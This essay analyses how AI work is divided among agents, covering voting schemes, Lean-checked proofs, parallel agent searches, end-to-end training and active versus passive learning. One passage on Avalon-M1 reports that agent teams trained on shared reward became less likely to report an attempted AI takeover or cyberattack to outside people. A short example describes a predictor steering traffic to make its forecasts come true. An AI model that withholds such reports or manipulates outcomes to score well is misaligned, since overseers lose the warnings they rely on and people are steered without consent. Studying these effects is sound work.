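For every move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The swapped sequence ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely. The odds in favor of the right move are therefore *p*^*k* to (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

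(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Error rate per vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.6% |

Without voting, a model that gets 0.1% of moves wrong would have about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁶ of finishing. The lead in votes needed to accept a move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so at that error rate a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion moves.

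MAKER also discards responses that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, while shorter ones were wrong around one time in a thousand. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them still helped because wrong answers tended to cluster on the same moves, and voting can't correct a mistake that most voters make.

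If one call costs *c* and a share *v* of the responses survives the discarding, the expected cost is about

*csk* / (*v*(2*p* − 1)).

The factor 2*p* − 1 is the average amount each vote adds to the right answer's lead, which rises by one with probability *p* and falls by one otherwise. With a 0.1% error rate, a lead of three and almost no discards, the puzzle takes about 3.2 million calls, or three per move. A cheap model can therefore cost less overall even if its error rate is slightly higher, and Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini.

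Larger pieces make voting much more expensive, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. By the paper's formula, a model with a 1% error rate would cost about twice as much if each call made 100 moves, and about 17,000 times as much if each call made 1,000.

The real run used a lead of three votes and got every move right, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. It worked because the prompt contained the strategy, the position was small enough to pass on in full, and the correct answer was short and unique. A few lines of code could produce the same moves, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to measure how reliably models carry out instructions. They call the result a "multi-agent advantage", but one agent that cleared its context after every move and used the same voting would do equally well.

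They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be but no one could find how. In a preliminary experiment, they also had the model propose the divisions and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying long numbers.

### Many searches at once

In September 2026, Anthropic's biologists gave Claude the open-ended task of searching a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 for further analysis and narrowed those to 20.

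One agent noticed a long series of regularly spaced repeats in the DNA beside the gene for an enzyme, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The agent counted the repeats, examined their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the scientific literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then ran the laboratory experiments. They found that cells copy the repeats into short RNAs, but they don't yet know what the system does.

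The agents could examine thousands of candidates without waiting for one another. If all 950 ran for the full 21 hours, one agent working at the same speed would have needed about 2.3 years. But 210 million tokens is only about 1,000 per enzyme, so the agents can't have studied most of the 200,000 closely, and the search depended on quick ways to discard uninteresting ones.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part as "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre calls the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished research that he had shared with Claude from a private account. He doesn't allege deliberate copying,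 but thinks it more likely that people contributed more prior knowledge and direction than Anthropic's account suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior specialists.

Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' transcripts, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. It also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, so its claim covers only the repeats beside the enzyme. If Mestre is right about the human direction, the case is still evidence that the search can be divided well, but much weaker evidence that a model can decide by itself what to look for.

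The agents in this search were copies of one general model. Another Anthropic project, on small proteins that bind to a chosen target, combined a general model with narrow ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source models that design and fold proteins, and screened the candidates. People had done some of the planning, though. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* notes that they supplied a prompt of roughly 16,000 words setting out a protocol.

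A broad search also needs a way to recognise the best result. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran the same agent eight times on each of several hundred tasks and compared ways of combining the attempts. These included a majority vote and an additional agent that looked at the eight answers, then searched the records of the runs and opened parts to check. The table gives scores for a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

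| Task | One attempt | Majority vote | Agent that checks the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard web questions | 27.4 | 32.7 | 56.0 |
| Medical answers | 8.7 | not applicable | 28.0 |
| Research reports | 37.5 | not applicable | 45.3 |

At least one of the eight attempts was right on 59% of the web questions, so the checking agent came close to the best score possible from choosing among them. Majority voting helped little because the right answer was often in the minority, and it can't be used on long reports, since no two are the same. Reading the records added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, averaged over the models and tasks, but the whole procedure cost more than eight times as much as one attempt.

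### A proof in 29,500 pieces

Each part of a mathematical proof relies on earlier parts, so one mistake can invalidate everything after it. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

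The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and records which ones each proof relies on. The agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next. The graph also included a plain-language description of each statement, so agents could search for results that had already been proved. Before the switch to Prove2Me, agents had duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

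A theorem statement makes a very good interface. The final proof has about 29,500 theorems averaging roughly 440 lines each, but an agent using a theorem only has to read its statement. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap, so errors don't spread to the work that depends on it.

Lean can't determine beforehand whether an unproved statement is true, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a related case in which one agent had estimated that a lemma (a minor supporting result) would take a few days, but another noticed that the planned proof relied on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that the project had estimated would take months.

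People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics or code, though they occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing one major theorem soon. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument, so earlier mathematicians had already done much of the high-level dividing. But the agents had to find thousands of intermediate statements that the account leaves out, so they did much more than carry out a known procedure.

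Teams of AI agents had already written smaller Lean proofs in the same way. In one week, 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 turned a 500-page combinatorics textbook into 130,000 lines of Lean, a hundredth the length of the Fermat proof. A Lean proof is a computer program, so the agents could merge their changes with ordinary version control software.

The Fermat run is strong evidence against the claim that very long, interdependent work can't be divided. The early failures also fit the design sense of "require", since the agents needed a good way to organise the work before they could finish it. The run is little evidence about cost or quality, because it wasn't a controlled comparison with one agent on the same budget. A single agent would also have had to divide the work, because the six billion tokens the team wrote would fill 6,000 contexts of a million tokens each.

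The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had no known proof to follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how they divided the work. He was combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward the corresponding situation in the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it worked out how long a central chain of mathematical transformations had to be.

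Alpöge describes a division between a person with a general idea and a model that made it work. He hadn't mastered all of the argument when he released it. In a footnote he warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A formal proof can be correct before any person has the overall impression of the subject that Ngo thought an essay's author needs.

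### What a checker makes possible

Suppose a worker gets each piece of a job right one time in ten, and all 50 pieces have to be right. The chance of getting every piece right on the first attempt is one in 10⁵⁰. If a perfect checker tests each attempt, the worker needs ten attempts per piece on average, or about 500 in all. If the checker instead passes 1% of the wrong attempts, about 8% of the accepted pieces are wrong, and the whole job is right only about 1% of the time.

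Deep work therefore needs an extremely reliable checker, while broad work can use a less reliable one, because a false positive among 20 candidate enzymes wastes some laboratory time but doesn't invalidate the other 19.

Lean itself has had bugs, and the usual protection is to run several checkers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean 4.33.1 would accept a fake proof of Fermat's theorem that was only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to that one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's small core checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Anthropic ran two external checkers on the Fermat proof. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several, including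 two formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A checker also can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Mathematicians can check this for a famous theorem by reading a short statement, and for Fermat's theorem a program compared the statement with the version in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. Checking this is harder for software, because somebody first has to say exactly what the program should do.

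In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced a way around part of this problem. They started from fuzz tests, which developers had already written to look for crashes by feeding a library many varied inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a proof for the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

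This work is broad because the libraries are largely separate jobs, and deep because each proof is a chain of dependent steps. Claude learned from the existing tests which parts of each library to examine and what counted as failure. The guarantees cover only the listed properties, for single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux system. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, however good the proof.

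### Work that nobody can check piece by piece

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The large divided projects fit this claim well. The deepest of them relied on Lean, Rocq or a vote over answers that had to match exactly. The enzyme search went further without an exact checker, but it produced only a list of candidates and one promising report. The slow part, finding out what the system does, is now left to people in a laboratory.

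After the Riemann proof, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. The Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding planner can check the price of the flowers and the capacity of the hall in advance but can't find out whether the guests get along until the day.

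The evidence from repeated attempts shows a less clear divide than the word "chasm" suggests. Across the three models that Lee and colleagues tested, the agent that checked the records gained 21 to 29 points over a single attempt on the web questions, which have one short answer. It gained only five to nine points on research reports, but 15 to 19 on medical answers, which are also long and open-ended. The scales differ, so these gains aren't strictly comparable, but they do show that a model can usefully check broad work when it only has to pick or combine the best of several complete attempts. A chain of 50 dependent judgments would demand far more of the model's judgment.

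People can also make some tasks easier to check, as with the software project's fuzz tests. Much of an accounting close already has checks. After a bank reconciliation, the ledger and the bank statement should agree apart from a list of explained differences, so a program can test each worker's result immediately. An estimate of a cost that the company hasn't yet paid can't be checked until the invoice arrives, perhaps a month later. The decision to raise money in March may never be checked, because nobody can see what would have happened if the company had waited.

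## Whether systems trained as a whole beat systems built from parts

People can often score the result of a job even when nobody can check its pieces, and developers can train a system on that score. In *end-to-end training*, they adjust every part of a system together to improve the final result, instead of training each part for its own task.

Suppose one program transcribes what an English speaker says and another translates the transcript into French. If developers train the programs separately, the transcriber learns to get as many words right as possible, and dropping "not" counts no more than dropping "the". A transcriber that gets 96% of words right but sometimes drops "not" would score higher than one that gets 95% right and never drops it. But the second would lead to better translations, so training on the final translation would favour it, even if no developer had thought about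 the word "not".

If systems trained as a whole have a large and general advantage, many tasks require a closely integrated system in the sense that services specified and trained separately would do them worse. In vision and speech recognition, single networks that learned from examples have largely replaced chains of hand-designed stages. The same change happened in translation, and researchers measured it as it happened.

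### How translation changed

Older "phrase-based" translation systems had several parts. One program matched up the words in pairs of translated sentences, another learned which word sequences are likely in the target language, and a third set the weight of each kind of evidence. A neural system is a single network that learns to turn the source sentence into the translation. For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds on the same English and Spanish texts. The table gives their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

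| English words in the training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the least text, the neural system translated a phrase about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. It overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words. Because the phrase-based system was built from separate parts, its model of likely word sequences could also learn from untranslated Spanish. Adding two billion words of untranslated Spanish raised its best score from 28.4 to 30.4, still just short of the neural system's.

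By 2016 Google had built a neural system to replace its phrase-based translation system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that human evaluators found about 60% fewer errors in the neural system's translations than in the old system's for several popular language pairs.

The amount of data a single network needs to win also fell as researchers got better at training networks. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) repeated the comparison on another collection of texts with only 100,000 words. An ordinary neural system scored 0, but one with a smaller vocabulary, smaller training batches and a few other changes scored 16.6, against 15.9 for the phrase-based system.

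### Shah's moving frontier

In his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Shah concluded from such cases that a system trained end to end will beat a structured one. About two years later he qualified this. For each task, he wrote, the unstructured system does better on the kind of examples it was trained on once data, computation and model size pass some threshold, and the structured system does better below it. Harder tasks have higher thresholds. Since all three quantities keep growing, unstructured systems take over one task after another, while people find still harder tasks that only structured systems can do. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached about human level or a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

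This view predicts that both sides will always have current examples, which makes it hard to refute. If a structured system wins, someone can always reply that the task doesn't have enough data yet. Better evidence against the view would be a task on which the structured system kept its lead through several generations of models.

Developers of AI agents describe something like Shah's frontier. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises them to consider what they can remove from a model's harness, the software that manages its tools and context, as the model improves. But an Anthropic engineer trying to get Claude to build complete applications added a multi-agent structure after simpler methods stopped helping. As models improve, the range of useful harnesses shifts rather than shrinks, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Bob's *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (2026).

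Some parts will probably stay separate however good the models become, because those parts are exact and take little compute to run. Better models write better proofs, but the people and agents who use those proofs still benefit from a checker like Lean.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler accepted in 2019 that end-to-end training is powerful, but argued that it suits single tasks, whereas a system that drives and makes witty conversation has at least two. He asked what inputs, outputs and objective anyone would choose to train one undifferentiated system for driving, conversation, AI research and everything else. He thought it more promising to train separate components for vehicle dynamics, interpreting scenes, predicting what people on the road will do, and talking to passengers.

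He also argued that developers can train a part in depth and reuse it, so a system that explores theoretical physics could use a part specialized in mathematics instead of discovering the mathematics itself. He thought systems built from such parts should also cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Shah agreed with the point about unfamiliar situations, and results from early translation systems support it. Koehn and Knowles trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. On legal text, a neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9, while a phrase-based system trained on the same documents scored 10.2. A neural system trained on software manuals translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused." When they trained both types of system on all five kinds of text, each did better on two kinds and they tied on the fifth. Broader training data therefore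 made up for much of what the neural system lacked in structure.

Developers can train one language model further with a different reward for each kind of task, so having many objectives doesn't require many systems. This largely answers Drexler's question about objectives, as well as his similar question from 2018. One model from November 2026, described below, was trained in 147 environments, each with its own way of scoring results, and all of this training adjusted the same parameters. The argument about reuse holds up better, although the part that developers reuse most is now the general model.

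### Services that learn together

Services can also keep separate jobs and still train together. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language-modelling service that supplies an automatic corrector, a text classifier and a translator. Each could send its errors back to the language model, which would adjust to serve them better. Shah agreed this was possible, but expected the language model's internal representations to become steadily harder for people to interpret as they adapted to the other services. Drexler was happy for services to exchange learned codes of this kind and to train together if they often worked together.

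Shah thought the safety benefits Drexler hoped for would then disappear. If people know what information a service receives, they can reason about what it could do. That is much harder if the information arrives as a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

Driving is a useful test because companies have tried several degrees of integration on the same job. Developers used to split driving into components that they largely engineered by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer would have to decide, for instance, how hard the car should brake to give a cyclist more room. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design. Wayve, another self-driving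 company, trains one network for the whole task and argues that this makes adapting to new cities easier.

Waymo's driving system is built from parts but trained as a whole, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component merges data from cameras, lidar and radar for quick reactions. Another, built with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. The components exchange learned numerical representations, and during training the error signal passes back through all of them. They also produce descriptions people can read, such as lists of objects and road features. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path.

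The companies' sensors, cities and fleets differ too much for their safety records to show which design is best. Still, all three have moved toward training the system as a whole, and the separate part that Waymo emphasises most is a checker. The drawback is that a company can't easily buy one of the learned components from another, because each component is trained to work with the particular codes that its neighbouring components produce.

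### One learner or several

How much data a system needs also depends on whether the pieces of the task affect one another. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one model that learns a whole task with *K* specialists that each learn one piece. Let *d* be the number of adjustable parameters in the single model, *d*ᵢ the number in specialist *i*, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible average reward. Leaving out some logarithms and constants, they prove that these numbers of training examples are enough:

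- one model: *d*/ε²
- specialists with independent pieces: (the largest *d*ᵢ)/ε²
- specialists whose pieces depend on earlier pieces: *K*²(*d*₁ + … + *d*_K)/ε²

Suppose four specialists each have a quarter as many parameters as the single model. If their pieces of the task are independent, they need a quarter as many examples as the single model. If the pieces are dependent, the formula gives 16 times as many examples as the single model needs, because an early specialist's errors can spread through the later ones. In that case, the four would need the same number of examples as the single model only if they had a sixteenth of its parameters in total.

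Developers may reward each specialist separately even though the pieces interact. Su and Wu show that if the separate rewards differ from the true reward by at most α, the specialists need examples in proportion to 1/(ε − 2α)² instead of 1/ε². With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the four specialists still need only about 70% as many examples as the single model. With α = 0.03 they need over 50% more, and with α = 0.05 or above the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples they have.

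These formulas are upper limits, so the real requirements could be much lower and the factor of *K*² much too high. Small experiments, some on made-up data and some on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, agreed with the direction of these results. The specialists learned faster than the single model when the pieces were independent, such as several unrelated questions, but more slowly when one specialist did the thinking and the next wrote the solution.

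The theory is about specialists with separate parameters. It says nothing about a team of copies that share everything they learn.

### A team trained on one score

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained such a team in *Avalon-M1*. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and training gives every token they write the same credit, based on the team's total reward. A time limit favors teams that work in parallel.

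The training changed how well the model worked in a team. The trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, scored higher as a team of up to eight than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while two general models without this training scored lower as a team on 12 of 16. Zarov and colleagues caution that those models may simply have had trouble with unfamiliar software. The comparison is evidence about the design sense of "require", because the trained model had learned to divide work that the other models divided badly.

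However, much of the team's advantage came from extra computation. The table compares the team with one agent that had to write as many tokens as the team, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

| Task (% score) | One agent | One agent, matched tokens | Eight separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
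| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Hard web questions | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with matched tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain. The team's more reliable advantage was speed. The team took an estimated 48 minutes per proof problem, compared with 132 for the single agent with matched tokens. These results compare ways of running one trained model, so they don't show whether training a team is better than using the same computation to train a single agent.

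Giving everyone the same credit also has a drawback, because each agent's reward depends on every other agent's luck. If the luck of nine agents is independent and equally variable, the shared score has nine times the variance of one agent's luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested signals that estimate each agent's own contribution. Before training, one such signal, measured for one role, had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in three-agent teams and 9% as much in nine-agent teams. But less noise didn't lead to better training in three-agent teams. Shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the two less noisy signals raised it by 3.3 and 3.4, differences that could be due to chance.

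Zarov and colleagues also found that in software projects, the share of hires with "lead" roles rose from about 1% to 11%, and teams reviewed one another's work more. The teams almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios, an attempted AI takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded outside reporting, though they didn't test that explanation. Drexler's design depends on people hearing about problems from the systems that monitor the work, so training a team only on its results could weaken that protection even if every message stays readable.

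A team of agents can also be a temporary step toward a single model. *AgentJet* (2026) describes a workflow for academic translation in which agents propose, review and modify a draft. Its developers used the workflow to train a single model that can work without the team.

### General models and specialists

Translation, Drexler's favourite example of a service, is a good test of Ngo's argument in *Comments on CAIS* that shared faculties and quick learning would favour one general system.

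*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that most leading systems translate incorrectly. For instance, leading systems translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy, and another model checks translations against them. The last column of the table gives a standard automatic quality score for the same translations.

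| System | Kind | Passed every rule | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 41.9% | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 31.8% | 81.9 |
| Gemma 4 | general | 9.3% | 81.7 |
| TranslateGemma | translation only | 6.5% | 84.3 |
| Google Translate | translation only | 1.6% | 82.8 |

When translations are scored by the rules, the best general models do far better than the specialists. The automatic score ranks the specialists higher, but human judges' ratings supported the rule-based ranking. On a smaller sample, the judges gave Gemini 77 out of 100 and Google Translate 39 before they had seen the rules. The selection of examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because contributors could submit only examples that at least eight of ten displayed systems failed, and TranslateGemma wasn't one of the ten.

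When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the rules, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, but it rose only to 12.9% when the models had to write their own rules before translating. The hard part was identifying the pitfalls. Splitting the job into listing pitfalls and translating gained little because the first step needs most of the understanding that the whole job does. This supports Ngo's claim about shared faculties.

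Specialists do better when size is limited or data is scarce. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, report that Meta's translation models, with one to eight billion parameters, match or beat a general model with 70 billion. The Meta models also cover more than 1,600 languages, many of which general models can partly understand but can't write. Some of the evidence comes from automatic scores, which may be unreliable in close comparisons (see the table above), but Meta also used human judges. Meta built the specialists from versions of Llama 3, a general model, so it didn't have to teach them language from scratch. They can also look up sample translations while they work, so they can adapt to a language without retraining, which weakens Ngo's point about learning speed.

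Ngo's prediction of merging has largely come true for models, but not necessarily for agents. Gemini can use the same capabilities to translate a contract in one call and a recipe in the next, but each call is still a separate, bounded service.

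## Whether systems that act learn better than systems that advise

A bounded translation call has only the text it receives. If a clause in a contract is ambiguous, the call can't check the earlier correspondence unless somebody supplied it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues from limits like this one that a system allowed to choose its own next step learns faster and predicts better, so even people who want only good answers have a reason to let their systems act. Gwern also expects agents to win in the market, which is a separate claim about incentives. If the argument about learning is right, some tasks require a system that acts, in the quality sense of "require", even when the product is only advice.

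### Choices inside a prediction

The argument begins with the observation that producing a good answer involves many choices, most of which happen out of sight.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to use | returning to an ambiguous word | none |
| How long to compute | spending more steps on a blurred photo | none |
| Which examples to train on | adding cats to a collection that is mostly dogs | none |
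| Which new examples to request | asking an expert to label the least certain photo | somebody's time |
| Which experiment to run | picking the next dose in a drug study | possibly large |
| Which move to make for a reward | closing a robot's hand on a cup | possibly large |

Gwern's next premise is that a learned choice usually beats a fixed rule at each of these levels. Translation networks improved with attention, a mechanism that lets them look again at important parts of a sentence. A medical trial that is adjusted in response to early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. The third premise is that the same methods teach a system to make such choices and to act in the world. They are mostly forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. So developers who keep improving a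 predictor will end up with something close to an agent.

Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent can do at least as well as the best adviser, and better wherever acting helps, because an adviser is just an agent that only answers questions. The proof has the same form as the theorem about the reader who sees everything, and a similar weakness, because it assumes an ideal chooser and a real one can do worse with more options. Gwern grants that the system needs enough data to learn when not to act. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models which deliberated and made few tool calls gave more accurate answers than models which called tools often.

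### Ten tests or 1,500 examples

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 doses of an antibiotic, numbered from lowest to highest, and wants to find the lowest one that kills a certain bacterium. The laboratory knows that the highest dose works and that every dose above a working one also works. A learner that picks its own tests starts with dose 512. If it works, the answer is among the lower 512 doses, and otherwise it is among the upper 512. Each test halves the number of candidates, so the learner finds the answer in ten tests.

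A passive learner instead receives results for doses picked at random, with repeats. It can't be certain of the answer until it has seen the lowest working dose succeed and the dose just below it fail. Seeing either result takes 512 examples on average, and seeing the other takes 1,024 more, for a total of 1,536. To have a 95% chance of seeing both, it needs nearly 3,800.

If narrowing the answer to eight doses is good enough, the learner that chooses its tests needs seven, and the passive learner needs about 250 examples. In general, reducing the error to ε in a problem like this takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) for the learner that chooses and to 1/ε for the passive learner. Gwern cites this result from the literature on active learning, in which learners select their own examples.

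The advantage is this large because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If exactly one of the 1,024 doses worked, and testing any other dose ruled out only that dose, choosing the tests would only halve the number needed, from about 1,024 examples for a passive learner to about 512 tests on average.

### Who makes the choice

The learner doesn't need to run the ten tests itself. An adviser could name dose 512, wait for a person to test it, and then name the next dose. Each recommendation requires only two numbers from the earlier tests, the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked. The adviser could therefore be a combination of separate services, each making one recommendation from those two numbers.

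An adviser may lose time because a person has to set up each test. If the test takes a week and the setup takes a minute, the loss is negligible. The laboratory could even save time by testing 31 evenly spaced doses at once and then the 31 doses inside the remaining gap, which takes 62 tests but only two weeks. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. It describes a workflow in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

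A person can't relay every movement of a robot's hand, though. Gwern points out that a collection of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a passive learner would have nearly nothing to learn from. An acting learner can repeat whatever came close and improve on it. Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict the moves in human games and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Learning by acting was clearly valuable, but all the acting took place in a game on a computer. Developers can also train a robot's hand largely in simulation, and then sell a service limited to gripping cups.

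The choices in the upper half of the table are even less of a problem for Drexler. Language models use attention for every token they write. His ideal translator could use it too and still be a service, because choosing which word to look at again doesn't require a long-term aim.

Gwern would resist drawing a line between systems that act and systems that advise, on the grounds that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment. Google Maps only gives advice, but thousands of drivers follow it, and the traffic changes. This matters most when developers reward a system for what happens after its answers. A traffic predictor rewarded for accuracy over the coming year could do better by sending everyone down the same few roads, which would make traffic easier to predict. The danger in this example comes from the reward, since the same predictor trained only on last year's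 traffic would not be rewarded for steering drivers.

### Where the ability comes from

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern after large language models had become widely used. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but doubted that most of their ability comes from acting. In his view, ability grows with the computation that goes into a model, and prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way to turn computation into ability. He compared a model trained to predict text to a forklift that does the "heavy lifting". The model accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and a light adapter on top turns it into a chatbot or an agent.

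Barak's main reason is speed. He imagines 3.6 trillion training steps and says nobody could complete them by having a model act and wait for rewards. At one second per reward, they would take about 114,000 years in sequence, or about six weeks with a million copies acting at once. Running a million copies is feasible in a simulator but impossible in most laboratories, so his argument is strong for learning from the physical world and weaker for learning from code, games and other things that run on computers.

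A training stage's share of computation is also a poor measure of what it contributes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. A version of the model trained on difficult reasoning problems but not on tool use received the same introductory agent training as a Qwen model, and did much worse on most agent tasks. Adding records of tool use to the earlier training on static data closed much of the gap, made later reinforcement learning more stable, and raised the performance the model reached.

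This supports Barak's view of the method and Gwern's view of the data. The model learned a good deal about acting by predicting a fixed collection of text, but the collection had to contain examples of acting. The developers made some of these examples by rewriting ordinary text as sequences of tool calls, and took others from the actions of another system in their own reinforcement learning runs.

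### What practice on multi-step tasks added

In 2025 and 2026, many developers used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, such as searching the web, running code and using the results, often with large gains. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a method in which a model generates tasks that need tools and is then trained to solve them, which more than doubled scores on tests with several rounds of interaction. Reinforcement learning also produced the large gain that Sun and colleagues' folding agent made on research questions.

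A system can sometimes practice without real tools or tasks that have an exact answer. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to imitate the tools and judged each turn against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria instead of making a single overall judgment. This takes fewer resources, though the model being trained could learn the simulator's mistakes.

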